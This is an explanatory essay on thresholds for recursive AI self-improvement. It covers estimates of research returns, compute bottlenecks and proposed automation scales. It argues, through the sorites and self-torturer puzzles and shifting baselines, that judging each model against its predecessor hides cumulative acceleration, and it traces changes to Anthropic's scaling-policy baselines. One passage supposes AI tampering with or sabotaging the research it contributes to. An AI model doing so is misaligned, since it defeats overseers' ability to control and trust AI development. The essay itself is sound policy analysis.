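Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort and concluded that r is probably above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also counted the computing power used in research. They took both efficiency and effort to have tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.

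The result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency one chooses. Cunningham and colleagues list several. Keeping their threefold growth in effort gives these values:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Main training run | 1.0 |
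| 3.5-fold | All methods together | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All methods together | 2.1 |

Published estimates are thus compatible with progress either fading or accelerating quickly. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these estimates unless efficiency is also improving faster.

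#### The position in 2026

The parameter r alone settles the matter only after full automation. For the period before that, Cunningham and colleagues multiply it by two other terms:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better software > 1

The authors measure capability with Epoch AI's capability index and estimate the third term at about 6.5. If r, the first term, is 1, the condition holds when each additional index point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, adopting it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

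They then check this against recent history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and may have been zero. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. Even if productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, that would be only about 9% per point. The product of the three terms would then be a little under 0.6, and progress would not yet sustain its own acceleration.

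This conclusion is uncertain because 9% is an average and the authors believe the figure is rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the bar. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and staff are only one input to research. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but it cannot show with any confidence whether the companies are above the bar.

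#### Whether anyone would notice

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, review and the other steps toward the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. When the expression is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effects of the gain die out.

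In Burtsev's model, the crossing is a real change in the process, but it is inconspicuous because gains that used to fade very slowly begin to grow very slowly. It has no fixed relation to how capable the AI is, and fast progress does not prove that it has happened, since a company can also speed up by spending more. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, but this does not establish whether the crossing has happened.

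Burtsev also finds that, however fast research runs, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R in the time it takes to develop a new model. With R at 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, that is at most 20% every half year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. R can also drop below 1 again as ideas become harder to find.

A policy that applies to one company can miss acceleration that the industry sustains as a whole. If two developers each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools, together they have an R of 1.1. Each could truthfully report that its own research does not sustain its acceleration, even though the industry's research does sustain the industry's.

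The crossing is therefore useful to a safety framework mainly as something to forecast. Cunningham and colleagues call estimating and tracking this quantity, and projecting when it might reach 1, arguably the most important empirical exercise in the field. Much of the data needed, such as the amount of computing power that companies devote to AI that does research, is not public.

### How limited computing power blunts a breakpoint

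All of these candidates look less sharp if research also has to wait for chips. Suppose waiting for experiments takes up 30% of a project's time, and AI does everything else 20 times as fast. By Amdahl's law the whole project speeds up by a factor of 3, and no improvement in the AI could take it past 3.3, so there is no steep climb towards 20.

How far this applies depends on whether more thinking can replace more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, computing power and researchers are good substitutes, so an abundance of AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. In their other model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little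 without extra chips. They had limited data and present this as a first estimate.

Eth and Davidson accept that scarce chips and long training runs would slow progress, but they doubt that either would stop it. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could run more of them. However, some new methods help only in very large models, so they would bring little benefit until researchers had more computing power.

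Other limits would produce only a temporary spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and takes the low-hanging fruit. Some of these easy gains run out quickly. For instance, code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can be made at most twice as fast. AI may also speed up only research whose results are cheap to check. Suppose training depends equally on two processes, each costing 1 unit, and AI cuts the cost of one to a tenth. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, and making that process free would only lower it to 1.

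These limits make a gradual rise more likely than a sudden one. But if chips limit research, a large new data centre could speed it up abruptly without any change in the models. In a note with the same title as their joint paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

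### Proposed scales of self-improvement

Because there is no single breakpoint, several researchers have divided the automation of AI research into levels. The best known scale has five levels and comes from a group in China, Duan, Liu, Tang and colleagues, who proposed it in *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 10, 2026). According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), people lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems take over more of it at the higher ones. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot software, describes the scale as running from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. It places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

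Other scales divide the process differently. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) defines four levels. At level 0 the system follows a fixed procedure, and at level 1 it adapts within a task. At level 2 it learns from experience by a fixed method, and at level 3 it also revises that method. Zhou and colleagues' six-level scale for robots requires an independent evaluator to verify the gains at the top level.

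*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested a simulated robot against this last scale. The robot ran on a fixed language model and could change only the text that the model read. After each of five separate improvement runs, it passed 18 to 42 more of 99 new test episodes than at the start, which was enough for level 3, self-improvement across tasks. Level 4 requires the robot to get better at improving itself. The robot made one change to how it improves itself, but the researchers could not establish over repeated runs that the change helped, and they did not show level 5. This kind of progress was hard to confirm in a small simulated system, and it will be much harder to confirm in a company with thousands of staff and constantly changing tools.

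The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. Level 3 means improvement across tasks on the robot scale, but in *Vision in the Era of Agents* it means revising the method of improvement, which is closer to level 4 on the robot scale. A policy that referred to "level 3" would have to name the scale.

Most of these scales classify research, but Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself") proposes one for regulation. Level 1 is ordinary research assistance, which needs no extra limits. At level 2 AI optimizes towards a fixed goal, at level 3 it forms its own hypotheses, and at level 4 it does most of the research. Level 5 is full self-improvement, which the proposal would in principle forbid without supervision. These levels are easier to relate to a company's actual work, but the boundaries are still conventions. "Most of the research", for example,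 could refer to hours, spending or results.

### Disagreement among experts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on research automation in July 2025. Participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026). Some observers see today's use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

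More data might not resolve this, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose AI came to write nearly all of a company's code while the pace of progress barely changed. Someone who expects a plateau would see this as confirmation that code was never the main constraint, while someone who expects an explosion could reply that Amdahl's law predicts this result until the last steps are automated too. CSET concludes that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It still wants companies to report more, because the existing evidence is too patchy even to follow the trend.

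The workshop took place before most of the growth in coding agents, and the range of opinion has not obviously narrowed since. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the rate of growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast concerns a different event from the one in the METR study, so a person could consistently hold both views.

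Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Whitfill and Cunningham note that some people use the term as soon as AI contributes anything to better AI, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating, or for AI that improves itself without people. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the first definition but has not begun under the last. Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use it as a technical term.

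The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to define a threshold for self-improvement that policies could use. It started a project with an $875,000 grant because, in its view, there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The first article in the project's series, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. It makes sense to consider configurations because the same model can be a coding assistant in one company and run a whole series of experiments in another. The project's page describes broad agreement that systems capable of self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

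## Why judging one model at a time can miss the total

Without a clear breakpoint, a company can reach its threshold through a series of small steps. If it judges each new model only by what that model adds, it may never find one that crosses the threshold. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning since antiquity, and their work helps show where it goes wrong.

### The sorites paradox

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. A single extra grain cannot turn something that is not a heap into a heap, so two grains do not make one either, and nor do three. After enough of these steps, it follows that a million grains do not make a heap, which is absurd. Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap. In its standard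 form, the argument runs:

1. One grain does not make a heap.
2. For any number n, if n grains do not make a heap, then n + 1 grains do not make a heap.
3. Therefore no number of grains makes a heap.

Philosophers call the middle line a tolerance principle, because it assumes that the word "heap" tolerates small changes. The argument works for any word that clearly fits one end of a series, clearly does not fit the other end, and seems to fit any two neighbours equally well. "Bald", "tall" and "blue" are the usual examples. A company can reason about its models in the same way:

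1. After the first model, the pace of AI progress is below the threshold.
2. If the pace is below the threshold before a release, the small gain from that release leaves it below the threshold.
3. Therefore the pace stays below the threshold, however many models the company releases.

The starting point is true and the logic is valid, so the tolerance principle must be false. Elson notes in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that philosophers widely agree that general tolerance principles are false, even though they find them compelling. This one is compelling because it resembles the true statement that no single model adds enough to double the pace. That statement is only about the size of one step, whereas the tolerance principle is about where progress stands after the step, which also depends on every earlier step.

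### Nine releases that each add 8%

Suppose a company's threshold is an acceleration factor of 2, and each of its next nine releases makes progress 8% faster than it was before that release.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from this release | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Acceleration factor | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 2.00 |

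If nine releases in a row each speed up AI research by 8%, the pace doubles (1.08⁹ ≈ 2.0). With releases two months apart, this takes a year and a half. No single release looks important, and a gain of 8% may be hard to tell from noise.

In this series, the tolerance principle holds for the first eight releases and fails at the ninth. But if the company held back the ninth model and changed nothing else, progress would still be 85% faster than the baseline. The doubling comes from the whole series, so assessors who look for a single model responsible for it will not find one.

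Amazon's assessments show how this can happen. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) both warn of cycles in which "each new model boosts the next" with little human oversight. But each report tests a single model's ability to do research by itself, using RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks with a limited computing budget. The tests suit Amazon's full-automation threshold, but they don't measure how much one model helps to build the next.

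*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a procedure that comes closer to measuring the danger. An assessor would quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. The result depends on which trend the assessor uses. Suppose the company's baseline pace is 10 points on a capability index every two months. In the two months after the ninth release it gains 20 points, which is double the baseline but only 8% more than the 18.5 points it gained in the previous two months.

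A per-model assessment can miss the total gain in two ways. If it compares each model only with its predecessor, many small gains can accumulate without any one of them reaching the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's High level keeps 2024 as its baseline, so a company applying it to the ninth model in a series would have to count everything that model can do, including what the previous eight could already do. But even with a fixed baseline, the assessment leaves out gains from tools and working habits that the testers do not reproduce.

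### Borderline cases

A threshold of exactly 2 at least makes it clear which release crosses it. Google's "substantially faster" has no number. A factor of 1.08 is clearly not substantial and 2.0 clearly is, but 1.47 and 1.59 are debatable. Elson calls a case like this a practical sorites. People discussing heaps can decline to classify the middle cases, but someone who has to act can't, because doing nothing is also a choice.

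Philosophers have three main theories of borderline cases. To compare them, suppose reasonable people would put the cut-off for "substantially faster" somewhere between 1.4 and 1.7.

Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that people cannot discover. On their view, one particular release makes progress substantially faster, and the tolerance principle fails there. Even defenders of this view admit that it is counterintuitive, since it is hard to see what could fix such a boundary. But it lets a company treat vagueness as ordinary uncertainty. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.4 and 1.7, there is a 23% chance that progress has passed it by release 5 and a 62% chance by release 6. A company that thinks tightening safeguards too late is four times as bad as tightening them too early should act at release 5, because the chance then exceeds 20%.

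According to **supervaluation**, nobody has settled exactly what "substantially" means. A statement is true if it holds under every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. "Progress is substantially faster" is false at release 4, neither true nor false at releases 5 and 6, and true from release 7. It is true that some release was the first to cross, because that holds under every acceptable cut-off, but it is not true of any particular release that it was the first. Elson argues that someone in this position should pick a point in the unclear zone, because every choice outside it is definitely worse than some choice inside. Here a company could defend tightening its safeguards at release 5, 6 or 7, but no acceptable cut-off would let it wait for release 8.

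One theory of vagueness holds that truth comes in degrees. "Progress is substantially faster" might be 23% true at release 5, 62% true at release 6 and completely true at release 7. If the same rise came in a hundred smaller steps, each step of the sorites argument would be about 99% true, and the missing 1% at each step would add up to the full difference between true and false. This theory fits well with safeguards that also rise by degrees. But someone has to justify the numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some concepts have several dimensions, which makes it hard to rank cases on a single scale. Research automation is probably one of them, because a company might be much faster at engineering but no faster at finding good ideas.

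The three theories differ about release 5, but under all of them the company has passed the threshold by release 7. The company therefore does not need to decide which theory of vagueness is correct before acting.

The philosopher Diana Raffman has also suggested why the tolerance principle seems so plausible. When people consider two neighbouring items together, they classify them alike, and they mistake this for a rule about each item considered alone. Staff compare models in pairs in this way when they read a new model's scores next to its predecessor's.

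The same reasoning can delay preparations. Elson discusses a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones marking a path, before nightfall. One stone makes no difference, so he always has a reason to start a little later, and he never starts. In Elson's more precise version, the cairn takes 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and there are ten hours until dark, so the shepherd can rest for two and a half hours and must then begin. Likewise, no single day's delay to a security upgrade matters much. But if the upgrade takes nine months and the company expects to reach its threshold in a year, it must start within three months.

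### The self-torturer

The sorites is about how to classify things, but a related puzzle is about a series of choices that each bring a reward. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he has a good reason to take the money. By setting 1,000 he would have $10 million but be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

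A developer has an incentive similar to the self-torturer's. Each release brings revenue and faster research, while the added risk may be too small to notice. Unlike the self-torturer, a developer can withdraw a model or add safeguards without giving up further progress. But much of the risk from AI falls on people outside the company, whereas the self-torturer harms only himself.

#### A step that costs more than it gains

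Defenders of standard decision theory deny that every step is worth taking. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy challenge the assumption that neighbouring settings feel the same. Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate this argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. He would not notice this difference in a single trial, but he would see it in his records. Counting these differences, he should expect slightly more pain at each step, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh another $10,000.

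Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this to the economics of pollution. The benefits of a little pollution can outweigh the harm, but beyond some level each further unit does more harm than good. Regulators aim for that level even though no single unit makes a visible difference.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of smoking. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, each choice to smoke is the same as the last. Standard theory then allows someone with stable preferences only two policies, always smoking or never smoking. Yet it seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and stop. Budolfson adds that, in practice, the man cannot know in advance where the best stopping point is, because he has never lived with that much pain or money. He might not recognise it even when he got there.

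#### A plan made in advance

Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes related views, including Michael Bratman's proposal that people should usually stick to a plan if they would later regret abandoning it. A safety framework is a plan of this kind, because the company commits to a threshold before it faces the temptation of the next release.

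White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this cannot explain what goes wrong when the man makes no plan. If he just assumes that he will stop in time, and ends up at 1,000, he hasn't broken a plan, but he has clearly made a mistake. White says the mistake is judging each setting only against the "shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". He proposes that the man should take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he ever made one. This rule would also apply to a company that had never set a threshold, provided it could see the series of small gains coming.

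When neighbouring settings are too close to compare, White adopts Erik Carlson's method of comparing settings further apart, such as 0, 50 and 100. A company could likewise compare every third release. In the running example, the acceleration factor would then go from 1 to 1.26, 1.59 and 2.00. Each step is a 26% gain, which is much harder to dismiss than an 8% gain.

#### An irrational series of rational steps

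Tenenbaum and Raffman think the whole pattern can be irrational even if no step in it is. Many projects, such as writing a book, require enough hours of work but no particular hour. Someone who takes every hour off will fail, although no single hour off caused the failure. On their view, the self-torturer must refuse the money at some point, but he may choose among various settings at which to stop.

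White objects that this account does not explain when a person may pass up the better immediate option. If a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, nobody should stay at the office to work on an article, even though finishing it requires working on it at some point. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that people satisfy the aim of avoiding pain to a greater or lesser degree, so the aim is not vague and every increase in pain counts against it. Elson objects that the puzzle is just another sorites. The claim that turning the dial always leaves the man better off is a tolerance principle, and like the others it is false.

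In Tenenbaum and Raffman's variation on Quinn's story, an amnesiac self-torturer faces the same choices, but each week he has forgotten the earlier ones and doesn't expect any more. He takes the money every time and ends up in agony, even though each decision was reasonable given what he knew. A company that compares each model only with the last one puts itself in much the same position, even though it has records of the earlier models and knows that more are coming.

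These disagreements are about why the self-torturer is irrational. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks he should go to 1,000. Under the proposals he could use, he would either compare settings that are far apart or keep to a limit he set earlier. Comparing each model with the previous release does neither.

### Normalisation of deviance

Quinn's puzzle is about one clear-headed person, but in organisations the standard itself can drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost with its crew in January 1986 because O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, failed.

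NASA had known about problems with the space shuttle's seals for years before the Challenger disaster. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how, after a flight, engineers would find out what had gone wrong and fix it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold weather but lacked the data to persuade managers to call off the launch.

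Vaughan spent ten years on a historical study of the decision to launch Challenger and rejected the popular explanation that managers under pressure had knowingly ignored the danger, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarizes two causes she found besides the schedule. Knowledge was scattered among groups that did not share it, and staff played down or explained away unwelcome test results. Both could happen at an AI company, where the team that builds internal tools may not know how much the newest model has sped up experiments, and each team may have a sensible explanation for its own small gain.

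Vaughan's study gives detailed evidence of how one organisation came to accept a growing risk. It cannot establish how often this happens, because she chose a case that ended in disaster, and organisations that accepted small departures from their standards without ever having an accident would not attract the same attention. Her later preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) discusses a similar process before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but that was at the same agency. The damaged seals were also a warning that something was wrong, whereas an AI model that speeds up research by 8% is working as intended. In both cases, though, people take the last situation they accepted as the standard for the next one.

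If that is the mechanism, threatening penalties may achieve little. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that deterrence fails when staff have come to see deviance as normal, because they do not think they are doing anything that calls for punishment. A record of the original standard is more likely to help, if somebody has to consult it.

### Drawing a line by convention

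One objection is that this argument overstates the problem of vagueness. There is no natural boundary between safe and dangerous driving, yet a speed limit of 50 km/h works well enough. A developer can likewise pick a number. Anthropic has done so with its doubling, and an earlier version of its policy, quoted by Chan and colleagues, was more specific, referring to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

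Some researchers doubt that a precise line would track the danger, but such a line could still be useful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of them said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the worry about an intelligence explosion. Speed limits are imprecise in the same way. A limit of 50 km/h doesn't exactly separate safe driving from dangerous driving, but it is useful because drivers know it in advance and police can enforce it without arguing about each case.

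The objection is therefore right that a company can draw a line through a vague concept. But a speed limit works because the police measure the car's speed. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and a driver doing 40 speeds up by 2 km/h every minute. A camera would catch her after six minutes. If the police instead checked whether any single press of the accelerator had added 50 km/h, she could reach any speed without breaking the rule.

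A 2x threshold can limit either the gain from one model or the running total. In the nine-release example, the per-model limit would never apply, because the largest gain is 8%, but the limit on the total would apply at the ninth release. Making the number lower or more precise does not remove this difference, since even a limit of 10% per model would let all nine releases through.

### The case for assessing each model

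One advantage of assessing each model separately is that the company has to decide whether to release it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise to withhold a model that reaches a critical threshold. That promise makes clear what the company will withhold and until when. A rule about the total pace of progress is harder to enforce, because there may be no single product to withhold when the company exceeds the limit.

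People can also test a model, and because its weights stay the same, an outside group can rerun the tests and check the results. The total pace of research depends on hiring, chips, tools and management as well as AI, and much of the evidence is confidential. A company that relied only on the total might spend months arguing about what caused a change in pace while releasing a plainly dangerous model.

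For some risks, it is right to assess each model on its own. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model is available, so the risk depends on how much that model can do. A model that improves only slightly on a dangerous predecessor is still dangerous, so the test should still compare the model with a fixed level of danger. Testing each model is also a good way to catch dangerous abilities before release, such as Astra's skill at hacking.

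These advantages are weaker for research automation, where the acceleration comes from everything the company uses together. That is a reason to add a cumulative assessment while keeping the tests of individual models, and a release is a convenient time to do both. In the running example, the ninth system card could report that the new model had sped up research by 8% and that research was now twice as fast as before the first release. To calculate the second figure, the company would need to have kept a measurement from before that first release.

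## What to compare with: a fixed past or the previous model

The company in the nine-release example sees the doubling only if it compares its current pace with the pace before the first release. Developers compare against different past periods, and Anthropic rewrote its test three times between May 2025 and July 2026.

### Three baselines for the same nine releases

Let P₀ be the pace of AI progress before the first release and Pₖ the pace after release k, measured for example in capability-index points per two months. A company can then calculate three ratios:

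- against a moving baseline, Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁
- against a fixed baseline, Pₖ ÷ P₀
- against a trend baseline, Pₖ ÷ Tₖ, where Tₖ is the pace the company would have expected by release k if the old trend had continued

The trend ratio depends on how the pace was changing before AI began to help. For example, the pace might already have been rising by 3% per release because the company kept hiring people and buying chips.

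| Release | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline (previous model) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Fixed baseline (before release 1) | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Trend baseline (3% per release) | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.53 |

With a threshold of 2, the company crosses at release 9 on the fixed baseline, at release 15 on the trend baseline, and never on the moving baseline. If releases are two months apart, the crossing on the trend baseline comes a year later than on the fixed one.

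The fixed ratio measures how much faster progress has become for any reason, while the trend ratio is meant to isolate the part that ordinary growth in staff and chips cannot explain. The fixed ratio is more relevant to the worry that society will have too little time to prepare, because faster progress shortens that time whatever its cause. The trend ratio is better for judging whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement, since that depends on why progress sped up.

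A trend baseline works only if the company stops updating the trend. If the company refits the trend to the last few releases each time, and every release improves by 8%, the ninth release falls exactly on the trend and its ratio to the trend is 1.00. That is even less informative than comparing each model with the one before, which would at least show the 8% gain.

The ratio to a fixed baseline is the product of all the model-to-model ratios since that baseline. A company that recorded 1.08 nine times could therefore multiply the readings and find that the total gain is about twofold. People would miss the total only if they looked at the latest reading alone.

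### Shifting baseline syndrome

The classic account of this mistake comes from fisheries science. In 1995 Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as normal. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. If a stock falls by 30% during each of four successive careers, each generation measures a 30% loss, but the total loss is 76%.

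Scientists who make this error, taking a depleted stock as normal, will also set a low target for its recovery. Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. One of his examples came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

Later fieldwork supported the idea. In a study published in 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, who had never seen the species that disappeared before they started fishing.

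Someone who joined an AI company in 2026 has never worked there without coding agents. This especially affects surveys. In March 2026, Anthropic asked its research staff how much more they produced than they would with no AI. That baseline is fixed, but the newest employees had to imagine it, while others could remember it.

The comparison with fisheries has limits. Overfishing destroys the earlier fish stocks that people forget, whereas an AI company can keep its old models and rerun them. The company also has a commercial reason to track its total speedup, because it wants its research to go faster, but it has less reason to track that total in order to tighten its safeguards.

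### How Anthropic's baseline changed

#### Version 2.2: two years of past progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used a fixed baseline, the average rate of progress between early 2018 and early 2024. The threshold was two years of progress at that rate within one year, measured by the increase in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic estimated the average rate at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold.

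The 35 was the product of three estimates of yearly growth: 4.2-fold from training compute, 2.8-fold from algorithmic efficiency, and 3-fold from post-training gains. Anthropic took the first two from published research but described the third as an "informal estimate". Any error in that estimate was squared in the threshold. If post-training gains had been 2-fold a year, the threshold would have been about 550-fold, and if they had been 4-fold, about 2,200-fold.

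The same policy also used a moving baseline. To decide whether a model needed full testing, Anthropic compared it with the last fully tested model. This baseline moved only when the company completed another full test, so gains from several smaller releases could add up between tests.

#### Version 3.0: what one model could do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) kept 2018–2024 as the baseline period but dropped the 1,000-fold figure. The threshold became a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It now depended on the ability of a single model, rather than on progress that Anthropic observed or projected across the whole industry, as in Version 2.2.

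#### Version 3.1: the pace expected without AI

Five weeks later Anthropic revised the test again. Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic explained that it meant the pace.

Its example of 81-fold growth instead of the usual ninefold helps show how much these two readings differ. If compute only triples, as it does in a normal year, efficiency has to grow 27-fold rather than threefold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year.

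Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments are about equally important in finding better methods. Labour then has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, so tripling the pace of efficiency gains takes a ninefold speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Redwood Research estimates about fivefold. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20% in Anthropic's example. The clarification therefore determined whether the threshold was near or far away.

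Version 3.1 also replaced the dated period with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This is a trend baseline, since the company has to estimate how much progress the same staff and chips would have produced without much help from AI. In its public announcement, Anthropic explained the ambiguity about productivity but not this switch, and said that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

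The 81-fold figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of what doubling would take, so it does not mean that Anthropic cut its threshold from 1,000-fold to 81-fold. The 35-fold baseline also included post-training gains, which the ninefold one leaves out. Without them, the old baseline would have been about 12-fold, fairly close to nine. Still, the acceleration factor depends heavily on the baseline. A year of 81-fold growth gives a factor of 2 against the ninefold baseline, but only about 1.2 against the 35-fold one.

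#### Version 3.4: faster than expected and faster than ever

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, added a fixed element to the trend baseline. Let E be the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and let F be the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. The current pace P has to be at least double both:

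P ≥ 2 × the larger of E and F

Three invented cases, with the pace in index points per two months, show what this adds:

| Case | P | E | F | P ÷ E | P ÷ F | Doubled under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | No |
| The company buys many more chips | 24 | 15 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.4 | No |
| AI doubles a steady pace | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |

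Anthropic made the change because of the case in the top row. New ideas have become harder to find, so progress would have slowed by half without AI, but AI has kept it at the old pace. If Anthropic compared only with E, as in version 3.1, it would find a doubling even though progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count such a case. If AI's help and the slowdown kept cancelling out, there could be a strong argument that the pace would stay the same, and the company wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It admits that this has been hard to turn into a workable test.

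This reasoning addresses the worry about speed, because a constant pace leaves as much time to prepare as before. It does less to address the worry about oversight, because in the top row AI contributes a great deal to the research and could have many chances to tamper with it. Anthropic has other thresholds that might apply here, one for AI that could replace its research staff and another for AI that it relies on heavily enough for sabotage to be plausible. The balance could also be temporary. If AI kept improving, it could eventually more than offset the slowdown, and a company that had ignored its growing contribution would have less warning. Counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one reduces this problem if the company forecasts well.

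The July wording is stricter than the April wording, since any pace that is double both E and F is also double E. In version 3.4, Anthropic also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

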